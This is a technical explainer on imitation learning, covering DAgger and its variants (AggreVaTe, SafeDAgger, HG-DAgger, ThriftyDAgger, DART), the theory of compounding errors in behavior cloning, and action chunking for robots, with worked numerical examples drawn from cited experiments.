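DAgger needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches. A computer program can do this easily if it can calculate the right action from any state. A human expert has to choose steering angles for a car that the learner is driving, and a real car has to drift toward the ditch before the expert can label that state. Later variants therefore let a person take over when the learner strays, or add noise to the expert's driving. In work on language-model agents, the expert can be a stronger model that labels the weaker model's transcripts.

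The other requirement is that some policy in the class fits all the collected data. If none does, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the bound still holds but is weak. This can happen when the learner lacks information that the expert has, such as a view of the car behind. It can also happen when a simple policy can't fit both normal driving and the strange states that the first learners reached. The policy may then lose some accuracy in the middle of the road to fit states it will never see again.

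The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss or some other training method with no regret. The linear models in the original experiments, with their standard penalty on large weights, have such a loss. The loss of a deep neural network isn't convex in its weights, so for most current systems the theorem gives reason to expect good results but doesn't guarantee them.

### The first experiments

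Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a 3D racing game. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls off, and the game puts it back in the center of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a person supplied the correct steering. Five times per second, the learner calculated the steering as a weighted sum of the color values in a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each iteration added one lap of data, about 1,000 images.

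Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the human driver's laps were all very similar and the extra ones didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 20 iterations, the SMILe policy still fell off the track about twice per lap. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after 5 iterations and never did after 15, and it steered more smoothly than the SMILe policy. Training and testing used the same track, so the experiment isolates the effect of the learner's own mistakes quite well, but it doesn't measure how the policy would drive on a new track.

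In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario has to run and jump through a stage without touching enemies or falling into gaps. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of future actions exactly. The learner had 27,152 yes-or-no features describing Mario's surroundings in the last four images, his condition and his recent actions. Five times per second, its four linear classifiers decided which of four buttons to press. Each iteration added 5,000 labeled states, and the score was the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

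Behavior cloning stagnated again, and Ross and colleagues identified why. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The learner sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle. The iterative methods collected examples of this situation and learned to get out of it. DAgger outperformed SMILe, and it also outperformed SEARN, an earlier algorithm that mixes policies gradually, at every mixing rate the researchers tried.

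The best DAgger policy, trained with $\beta_i$ halving each iteration, covered 3,030 units, or about 71% of an average stage. When the expert controlled Mario only in the first iteration, the policy covered 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that an unaided early learner fills much of its dataset with near-identical images of Mario stuck in one place, while occasional help from the expert frees him and makes the data more varied. But the difference is under 2%, which is weak evidence for sharing control. With $\beta_i = 0.9^{\,i-1}$, the policy learned much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended.

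They also applied DAgger to handwriting recognition, using about 6,600 words with more than 52,000 characters. The program read each word from left to right, and its input for each letter included its own guess for the previous letter. The correct transcription served as the expert. They trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this until each tenth had been the test set once.

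| Method | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each character read by itself | 82.0% |
| Previous letter as input, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| Previous letter as input, DAgger | 85.5% |

DAgger removed about an eighth of the errors that remained when training always supplied the correct previous letter. This is a much smaller effect than in the games, and the setup explains why. A wrong guess changes only the part of the next input that encodes the previous letter, and the image of the next character is the same as it would have been anyway. SEARN did about as well as DAgger here, even in a version that replaces the whole policy at every iteration, which had been unstable in *Super Mario Bros.*

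### AggreVaTe and the cost of each mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that this can go badly wrong on a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert just goes straight, and the learner can copy that perfectly. A learner that drives off the cliff at the first of 100 steps and then copies the expert has an error rate of only 1%. A learner that stays on the road but steers slightly wide three times has an error rate of 3%, so DAgger's measure ranks it as the worse driver.

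*AggreVaTe* (Aggregate Values to Imitate) estimates the cost that follows an action. In every run, it picks a random step $t$. The learner acts until that step, the agent then tries some action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the expert acts for the rest of the run. The algorithm adds up the costs from step $t$ onward to get one estimate of $Q^*_t(s,a)$. It adds the state, step, action and estimate to the data from all earlier iterations, then trains the next policy to choose actions with a low cost.

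Suppose 60 steps of the run remain after the random step, and that steering slightly wide costs 1 while driving off the cliff costs 60. A policy that steers wide in 5% of such states has an average extra cost of 0.05, and one that drives off the cliff in 1% of them has an average extra cost of 0.6. DAgger would count five times as many mistakes for the first policy, but AggreVaTe would assign the second a cost twelve times as high.

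With enough data and iterations, the learner's extra cost is now at most $T$ times the average extra cost per step of the policy in the class that best fits the collected data. There is no separate factor $u$, because the measured costs already include the damage that each mistake does. The bound is therefore lower when mistakes are frequent but almost always harmless, whereas DAgger's bound multiplies all mistakes by the worst case.

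AggreVaTe collects data slowly, because a run of 100 steps gives it a single example, while the same run gives DAgger 100 labeled states. If AggreVaTe tries actions at random, many of its examples also measure the cost of actions that no sensible policy would choose. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, to get a reasonable policy from fewer runs, and then refining it with AggreVaTe. Slow data collection is less of a problem in tasks such as handwriting recognition, where a program can often calculate how many errors will follow from a given guess.

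AggreVaTe also inherits DAgger's dependence on a learner that can match the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a long, safe road. An expert who takes the narrow road arrives quickly, so that road has the lower measured cost. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, the learner will choose it anyway and eventually fall, even though the learner could have driven the long road safely.

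For such cases they offer a variant that starts from states a good policy would visit, such as the expert's, tries an action, and lets the *learner* finish the run. The measured cost is therefore the one the learner would incur. The variant's guarantee covers only policies that visit states similar to the starting ones. In the two-route example, the expert's states all lie along the narrow road, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that takes the safe route.

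*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy to maximize it. The paper proves that when the learner can't match the expert, it helps to practice from a wider set of states than the expert's own, including states that good policies within the learner's reach would visit. In the example of the two routes, that means practicing on the long road.

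## Recovery data without letting the learner fail

DAgger lets a partly trained policy control the machine and asks an expert to label the states it reaches with the correct actions. This does little harm in a video game. But when Laskey and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the expert. A real humanoid that walked so badly would probably break.

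People also label badly when their labels don't move the machine. A driver turns the wheel a little, sees what the car does, and adjusts. If the learner has full control, the driver's wheel has no effect, so the driver gets no such feedback. Giving the driver control at random steps isn't much better. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that the driver feels the switching as a lag in the steering and may change how they drive, so the learner copies habits the person doesn't normally have. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) found that people's corrective labels can be very inconsistent. It also suggests that DAgger-style data can be better for simple models such as linear classifiers, but that ordinary demonstrations may do about as well with deep networks and enough data.

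Labeling also takes a lot of the expert's time. In the racing simulator used in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), one iteration of DAgger collected up to 390,000 states. A person labeling them all at the simulator's rate of 30 decisions per second would need about three and a half hours.

### Rules for handing over control

Several variants of DAgger keep its growing dataset but use a rule instead of a random choice to decide whether the expert or the learner acts. When the expert acts, they control the car, so their actions are ordinary driving data.

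Zhang and Cho's *SafeDAgger* hands over control when it predicts a large gap between learner and expert. A small extra network, the safety policy, looks at the current state and predicts whether

$$\|\pi(s) - \pi^*(s)\|^2 > \tau$$

Zhang and Cho set $\tau$, the threshold on the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's steering angles, to 0.0025. This allows a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the initial behavior cloning, about 22% of the training examples exceeded the threshold. The safety policy learns from examples the expert has labeled, then predicts whether the learner will exceed the threshold without consulting the expert. Only the states it flags go into the dataset.

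In the simulator, the learner trained on seven tracks and drove on three others. By the third iteration, the SafeDAgger policy completed every lap without collision damage, and it had improved much faster than a DAgger policy trained on the same number of examples. Even the behavior-cloning policy drove perfectly when the safety policy could call in the expert, which then drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. Because that expert was a program with access to the exact positions of all the cars, the experiment doesn't show how a person would cope with suddenly having to take over the driving.

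The same steering error can be harmless on an open road and fatal beside a wall, so Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that any single threshold on the gap between the learner's steering and the expert's is too strict in some places and too lax in others. Their learner is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree on states that resemble the training data and to disagree elsewhere. The learner may act only if its average action is close to the expert's and the variance among its networks' actions is low.

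They compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds set so that both let the learner act in the same number of states. The gap condition admitted states across the pendulum's range, including dangerous ones, where the learner matched the expert by chance. The variance condition admitted states near the training data. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition also produced better learners than the gap condition for the same loss of performance during data collection. Using both conditions always made data collection safer, but it improved the learner only slightly, and only at one of the settings they tried.

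EnsembleDAgger treats familiar states as safe because it assumes that experts stay away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to failure to finish the task. For example, every demonstration of threading a needle includes the needle's eye, so the ensemble's networks may agree there even though a tiny error ruins the attempt.

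In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a human expert judges that the situation is becoming unsafe. The expert then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety, and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries enter the dataset. Kelly and colleagues also use an ensemble, but only to measure risk. They record the ensemble's variance each time the human takes over and average the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started from states above this threshold as from states below it.

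Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road, with a safety driver on board. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert actions, and each could add up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In the test data, the behavior-cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. But the reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometer, and one collision against zero over that distance is very weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues present the result as a reason for further testing.

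A human gatekeeper has to watch constantly and react quickly, which gets harder with every additional robot. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the robot ask for help, within a budget. The robot calls the human if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble. Risk is one minus the estimated chance, discounted for delay, that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, so it can flag even a familiar bottleneck. The robot takes control back only when its proposed actions are close to the human's and the risk has fallen below its median.

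The human chooses the fraction of time steps at which they are willing to be called. With a budget of 1%, the novelty and risk thresholds are each set to the value that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed. Together the two tests can trigger calls at almost 2% of steps, as they did in the main experiment, where novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The budget also doesn't limit how long the human stays in control once called.

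In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started with 30 human demonstrations, and behavior cloning received extra demonstrations to make up for the help the others would get. The comparison also included LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer interventions. The table gives each policy's successes in 100 attempts without help, and the average human effort in successful training episodes.

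| Method | Successes without help | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but kept them busy longest, so it also collected the most human data. The extra data doesn't explain its whole lead, since a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game between interventions. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, where the participants had to watch all three robots and couldn't play. The two methods performed similarly on a real surgical robot that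 routed a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, objected that all of these switching rules came from intuition, and derived one from a bound on the learner's loss. The expert takes over when the learner's next action would lose more than $p$ in expected reward, assuming the expert acted from then on. If $\delta$ is the fraction of steps at which this happens and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the states recorded during the expert's interventions, the learner's total loss of reward is at most

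$$pT + \delta\,\epsilon\,T^2$$

If $p$ is zero, the expert does all the driving, $\delta$ is 1, and the bound is the same as behavior cloning's, $T^2\epsilon$. With a horizon of 100, an error rate of 1%, a threshold $p$ of 0.01 and interventions at 5% of steps ($\delta = 0.05$), the bound is $1 + 5 = 6$, compared with 100 for behavior cloning. It is hard to know how much reward an action will lose. A trained program can often estimate this, but a human driver can't easily put a number on it.

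Handing over control early also leaves gaps in the data. If the expert always takes over before the learner gets far off course, the dataset contains no states further out, and the learner may reach them once nobody is supervising it. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in all 20 attempts when it could call for help, but failed in 27 of 100 when it couldn't.

### Disturbing the expert

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) collects recovery data without ever giving the learner control. While the expert steers, software adds random error to the commands, and the vehicle executes the altered commands. The vehicle drifts a little and the expert steers it back, so the recording contains a recovery. The labels are the actions the expert intended, without the added error.

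Laskey and colleagues fit the noise to the learner's own mistakes. They collect some demonstrations, train a learner $\hat\pi$ on them, and compare its actions with the expert's in recorded states held out from training. For continuous actions, they use Gaussian noise with covariance

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}\right]$$

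The noise is Gaussian, centered on the expert's actions, and chosen to make the learner's actions as likely as possible. If the learner usually gets the speed right but the steering wrong, most of the noise goes into the steering. The next demonstrations use this noise, the learner trains again on all the data, and the procedure can repeat.

This estimate is usually too small, because the learner makes fewer errors in the expert's states than in its own. So the designer guesses $\alpha$, the total squared error that the finished learner will make in a run, and rescales the noise to match:

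$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

On the road with two positions, where actions are discrete, the fitted noise replaces the expert's action 1% of the time, which is how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the expert's states. Ten runs of 100 steps then yield about 10 images of the edge. DAgger collected 228 in its first iteration with the learner driving, but the van was at the edge for nearly a quarter of that time.

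Laskey and colleagues found that DART's policies matched DAgger's on all four simulated walking and running robots they tested. On the humanoid, DART needed a third of the computing time, and the noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%. They also asked four people to teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle by pushing other groceries out of the way. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more with each method. The success rate was 49% for behavior cloning, 79% for DART with three times the fitted variance, and 72% with six times. The larger noise may have been too much for the people to handle. Laskey and colleagues' theory assumes that noise doesn't affect how the expert controls the robot.

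DART's noise is also random at each step, whereas a learner tends to make the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of road. If each step pushes the van 10 centimeters to a random side and nobody corrects it, the van is typically about 50 centimeters off after 25 steps, compared with 2.5 meters if every push is to the left. Noise with the right average size can therefore still miss the places that a consistent error leads to.

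### Shifted cameras and edited recordings

Designers can also create the missing states without disturbing anyone. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016) describes an NVIDIA driving network that was trained on shifted images, much as ALVINN was, but used extra cameras to capture some of them. One camera on each side of the central one recorded what the road would look like from a car too far left or right. Software transformed these images to produce further shifts and rotations, and changed each steering label to one that would bring the car back within two seconds.

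*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a driving network from Waymo, took a top-down drawing of the road and traffic as its input, so the car's position was easy to change. The researchers displaced the car partway along a recorded drive and fitted a smooth path from there back to the human driver's route. Some edited paths ran into other cars or off the road, so they added training penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

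Both methods assume that the designer can calculate the correct action in the displaced state, since nobody demonstrated it. This is reasonable for a car that has drifted half a meter on an empty road, but less so in traffic, where the recording shows how other drivers reacted to the car's original position, not how they would react to the new one. DART doesn't need this assumption, because the expert is in the displaced state and shows what to do. But it needs a machine that can tolerate the disturbance, and it rarely gets far from the expert's usual path.

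The side cameras also cover only errors of position and angle, so they don't produce images of a car that has braked for no reason and has traffic closing in behind it. A designer would have to foresee that error to create data for it, and some errors are hard to foresee. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a designer would have had to guess that the learner would jump too late and get stuck against an obstacle, whereas DAgger's learner got into that state itself.

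### Corrections in recent robot training

Collecting corrections may not need to be as elaborate as it is in DAgger or DART. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, adding noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations is enough to prevent errors from compounding exponentially, without retraining the learner and going back to the expert for more labels. In tests on a simulated running robot, sufficiently large fixed noise did about as well as the iterative methods. On a humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than fixed noise, because DAgger's early learners performed badly and DART's fitting could shape the noise too aggressively.

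This seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that untuned noise worked badly, but they had set the variance to 1 in every direction for every task. Zhang and colleagues also found that the size of the noise matters. Fixed noise may remove the need for repeated fitting, but someone still has to choose a suitable noise level. The proof also assumes that the expert reliably recovers from small disturbances and that the learner observes the full state. Both assumptions may fail when a tired person teaches a robot that sees only camera images.

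Robots that learn from their own attempts still need people nearby. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that real attempts take time, equipment and often a person to supervise and reset the scene, and that a failure may leave the robot in a state where it can't continue its original plan. They recommend keeping usable records of what the robot observed, what it did and what happened for later training, and validating newly trained weights before release. They count dependence on human help as one measure of a robot's autonomy, but warn that withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe or leave the task unfinished. The same caution applies to methods like ThriftyDAgger, where the operator sets the intervention budget before anyone knows how often the robot will need help.

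## When compounding is mild and when it is severe

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how close practice comes to it. Two imagined terrains help sort their results. In a *valley*, the ground slopes down toward the path from both sides, so deviations shrink on their own. On a *ridge*, the ground slopes down away from the path, so deviations grow. Suppose a walker steps 1 centimeter too far to the left at every step. If the valley halves the existing deviation at each step, the walker never gets more than 2 centimeters off the path. If the ridge enlarges the deviation by 5% at each step, the walker is 26 meters off after 100 steps.

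In a task with high recoverability, the expert can return from any single mistake with little loss in performance. The learner may not know how to return, so its errors can still compound severely.

### Three regimes of difficulty

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation problems into three regimes, Easy, Goldilocks and Hard. It assumes unlimited recordings of the expert, so the learner's error rate $\epsilon$ on states the expert visits comes only from limits on what the learner can represent.

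In the Easy regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, so with enough data $\epsilon$ falls to zero and there are no mistakes to compound.

In the Hard regime, the policy class doesn't contain the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Recordings of the expert contain no examples of how to act in those states, so Spencer and colleagues consider a total error of order $T^2\epsilon$ inevitable unless the learner can query the expert.

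In the Goldilocks regime, the class doesn't contain the expert either, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner visits. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. As before, let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one mistake when the expert takes over afterward. Behavior cloning's extra cost is then at most the smaller of $CuT\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$.

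For example, suppose the edge of the road appears in 1% of the expert's images and 10% of the learner's, and the learner makes mistakes only at the edge, where it is always wrong. Its error rate is 1% on the expert's images and 10% on its own, and $C$ is 10. Over 100 steps it makes 10 mistakes on average. With $u = 1$, that equals $CuT\epsilon$, while the $T^2\epsilon$ bound is 100.

Spencer and colleagues claim that the standard benchmarks for imitation learning all fall in the Easy regime. For each of seven simulated control tasks, they trained an expert network by reinforcement learning, recorded 25 runs of it, and cloned it with seven random seeds. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking figure, the clones scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the clones scored slightly higher than the expert. The largest shortfall was 20%, on the four-legged Ant, but the clones'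 scores there varied so much that the gap may be noise. Some earlier papers had reported that behavior cloning failed on such tasks, but it did reasonably well when Spencer and colleagues repeated those experiments with stronger optimization and other types of network.

These scores show how well one network can copy another that sees the same state, but a human driver is harder to copy. Spencer and colleagues list several driving projects in which the learner came to rely on its own earlier behavior. A driver who is braking at a yellow light is nearly always still braking a moment later, so a learner that knows its previous action can fit the recordings very well by repeating that action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues therefore ask for benchmarks where the learner can't represent the expert exactly but the expert's recordings cover the states the learner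 reaches.

### Too few recordings

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that queries don't help at all in the worst case. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but their learner is limited in a different way, by having only $n$ recorded runs. It can represent any expert because it may choose an action separately for every state and every step.

If the environment has $S$ states and the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning from $n$ recorded runs of $T$ steps loses at most $S\,T^2/n$ in expected reward, ignoring constant factors. No learner can guarantee a better rate, even if it acts in the environment for $n$ runs and asks the expert about every state it visits. The loss comes from states that appear in none of the $n$ runs. A state that occurs in 1% of runs is missing from 100 recordings 37% of the time. When the learner reaches such a state, it has no data on what the expert would do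 or where each action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues construct an environment in which a wrong guess there loses a lot of reward.

In that environment, even the expert can't return to its usual path without a large loss, since queries would help if it could. So Spencer and colleagues are right that a learner in the Hard regime needs queries to do well, but queries aren't enough in every environment, as Rajaraman and colleagues correctly argue.

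Knowing the environment's dynamics helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm copies the expert in recorded states. In other states, it uses the dynamics to calculate which states it will reach, and chooses actions so that it visits them about as often as the expert does in the recordings. Its loss is at most about $S\,T^{3/2}/n$, a tenth of behavior cloning's bound when the horizon is 100.

### Logarithmic loss

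The learner in that proof has a separate rule for every step, whereas nearly all practical systems use one network throughout the run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this difference matters a great deal. They train the learner with the *logarithmic loss*, the usual loss for language models. If the learner gives probability $p$ to the expert's action, the loss for that step is $\log(1/p)$. These losses add up over a run to $\log(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the learner would choose all of the expert's actions in that run. Minimizing this sum therefore finds the policy most likely to reproduce the expert's whole runs.

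Besides the horizon $T$ and the cost $u$ of one wrong action, now counted in lost reward, their bounds use these quantities:

- $G$ is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's.
- $n$ is the number of expert runs. For DAgger, $n$ is the number of runs in which the expert labels the learner's states.
- $K$ is the logarithm of the number of policies in the learner's class, a measure of how much there is to learn.
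- $R$ is the largest total reward possible in one run.

The table leaves out constant factors and a small term for the confidence level. All three bounds assume that the expert is deterministic and that the class contains it.

| Method | Bound on $G$ | If each step can earn up to 1 ($R = T$) | If a whole run can earn at most 1 ($R = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, counting mistakes (older analysis) | $RTK/n$ | $T^2K/n$ | $TK/n$ |
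| DAgger | $uTK/n$ | $uTK/n$ | $uTK/n$, with $u \le 1$ |
| Behavior cloning with logarithmic loss | $RK/n$ | $TK/n$ | $K/n$ |

In full, the last bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. With a million policies, 1,000 recorded runs and a task that either succeeds or fails, the learner's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, with 95% confidence. This holds for a run of 100 steps and equally for one of 100,000.

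The older analysis loses a factor of $T$ when it converts the error rate per step into an error rate per run. Suppose a learner errs in 1% of the expert's states, and a run has 100 steps. It might err at every step of one run in a hundred, or once in every run, and the older analysis has to allow for the second case. But a policy that errs in every run would also disagree with every recording, so training would have ruled it out. The remaining policies disagree with the expert in a fraction of runs that is at most of order $K/n$, and each such run loses at most $R$.

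This fraction is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement, as in the proof of the quadratic bound. So the bound applies to the learner's own runs with no extra factor for the change in states. The learner may still lose everything after a first mistake. The improvement comes from showing that first mistakes are rarer than the older analysis allowed.

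If the learner fits the recordings perfectly, this reasoning doesn't need the logarithmic loss, and Foster and colleagues prove the same rate for counting mistakes. The choice of loss matters when some training error remains. That error can raise the bound by up to $RT$ times its size if the learner counts mistakes, but only by up to $R$ times its size with the logarithmic loss.

The other conditions matter more. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, $K$ grows with $T$, and the loss again grows with $T^2$ when every step can earn a reward. This agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues. In this case, DAgger can do better than behavior cloning if $u$ is small. If the expert picks its actions at random, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy can then grow with $T^2$, though it grows only with $T$ when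 recoverability is high.

When the policy class shares parameters across time steps and contains the expert, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on behavior cloning for every policy class. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, including those that query the expert, has a loss proportional to $T/n$. Querying doesn't help in this problem even though $u$ is 1, which means that one mistake adds very little loss.

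### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon. In each task, the expert was a trained network, and a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, learned from the expert's runs. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 per run at every horizon, the case where the theory predicts no growth with horizon.

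On Walker2d, with horizons from 50 to 500, the shortfall was about the same at every length. On BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies, it shrank slightly as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer runs contain more examples. Since the rewards were scaled, a constant shortfall means the learner loses the same fraction of the expert's reward at every horizon. If there is a reward at every step, the total loss would still grow in proportion to the horizon.

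In the text task, by contrast, the shortfall increased with the horizon when the number of recordings was fixed. A small language model received an unfinished sequence of three types of brackets and had to close all the open ones in the right order, earning 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. The shortfall also increased in a simple driving game with obstacles, but only slightly.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder. An expert that can close a long sequence of brackets is a more complex function than one that closes a short sequence, so $K$ grows too. As a check, they measured the size of the expert network's weights, a rough indicator of complexity. It grew considerably with the horizon in the bracket task and much less in the driving game. The explanation is plausible, but the measurement is indirect. The explanation also limits what the theorem can predict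 about longer tasks, because in many of them the expert's job gets harder with length.

It also isn't clear that the theorem covers Walker2d, where the actions are continuous forces on the joints and the expert always took the same action in the same state. The task may therefore explain the flat line more than the theorem does.

### Stable systems that the learner destabilizes

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* explains why the logarithmic-loss guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous actions. The guarantee requires the learner to reproduce the expert's actions exactly in most runs, which is possible when the actions are words or buttons. Steering angles almost never match exactly. A learner can estimate a reasonably smooth function to within about $1/n$ from $n$ noiseless examples, but the bound is still $R$, the most the learner could lose anyway.

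With continuous actions, small errors can grow exponentially even when the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step, both with no control and under the expert's control. In some such problems, a learner can copy the expert's actions closely on the expert's states, yet its loss when it acts for $T$ steps is at least about $1.05^T$ times that copying error, up to a ceiling. The factor is 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and about 17,000 for 200. This result applies to any algorithm that learns from recordings of the expert and produces a smooth policy that is either deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state.

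The proof uses two systems that need opposite control. In a simplified version, two vehicles drift back toward the center of the road without steering, and 80% of any displacement remains after each step. A positive steering command pushes vehicle A to the right and vehicle B to the left. If $x$ is the displacement to the right, expert A gives the command $-0.5x$ and expert B gives $+0.5x$. Each expert reduces the displacement of its own vehicle to 30% of its previous value at each step. If the experts swap vehicles, the displacement grows to 130% of its previous value at each step, and 1 millimeter becomes 19 centimeters after 20 steps.

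In the paper's construction, the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which of the two systems the learner will control. Giving no command would be safe in both, but it would copy the expert poorly on the recorded states. A smooth policy also can't copy the expert on those states and switch abruptly to giving no command at nearby ones. So whichever policy the learner picks, its own commands destabilize one of the systems.

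A system can be recoverable and still have this problem, because recoverability is defined with the expert back in control after the mistake. Stability with the *learner* in control would prevent it. If the system is stable in this sense, the paper proves that the learner's cost is at most a constant times its total copying error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. A designer who knows the dynamics can restrict training to policies that keep the system stable. Without that knowledge, a designer can't confirm stability from the recordings alone.

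The paper simulates one of its hard systems, in which the expert stays at zero along one direction. Ordinary behavior cloning drifted along that direction, and the drift compounded. Sending zero or even random commands produced larger errors than any learned policy at first but smaller ones in the long run, because the system settled by itself.

### Three ways out

The exponential result covers only simple policies that choose a new action at each step from the current state, so one way to avoid exponential compounding is to use a different kind of policy. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before observing the state again.

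The vehicles show why planning several commands at once can help. Suppose the learner drives vehicle A but has learned expert B's steering. If it chooses a new command at every step, the displacement grows to 8.2 times its initial size after eight steps. Now suppose it plans the commands that expert B would give in vehicle B, where the displacement would shrink quickly. These commands soon fade to almost nothing, and vehicle A's natural drift brings it back. After eight steps, the displacement is about two thirds of its initial size with chunks of four commands, and about one third with a single chunk of eight. The plan is still wrong, but within a chunk, new errors no longer affect the next command. On a ridge, where a vehicle slides away without steering, it would keep sliding away under a fixed plan.

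Another option is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Its randomness can differ from state to state, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it. In the simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behavior cloning, and chunks of four and eight actions reduced the drift further. For a broader class of smooth random policies, the paper proves a weaker negative result, that the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with more data than the copying error does.

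The remaining remedy is better data. If the expert's runs spread densely enough over the surrounding states, the errors of plain behavior cloning compound very little, even when the system would be unstable without the expert's control. This supports adding noise to the expert's actions, as DART does. Without such data, the error in an unstable system grows exponentially for every method that learns only from recordings, whatever form the policy takes.

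### Why chunking helps real robots

Most robots that learn from human demonstrations now use action chunking, and some act for half a second to a second without new observations. Researchers have usually attributed its success to the robot making fewer decisions, so that errors compound less. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking mainly compensates for the robot's lack of memory.

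Robot policies typically see only the last one or two camera frames, while people use their memory of what they have just done to decide what to do next. Suppose an expert always pauses for 16 steps before grasping an object. A policy that can't tell how long it has paused can at best match the average pause by starting to move with a chance of 1 in 16 at each step. It then moves within the first four steps 23% of the time and is still waiting after 48 steps 5% of the time. A policy that commits to a longer sequence of actions has to make this choice less often.

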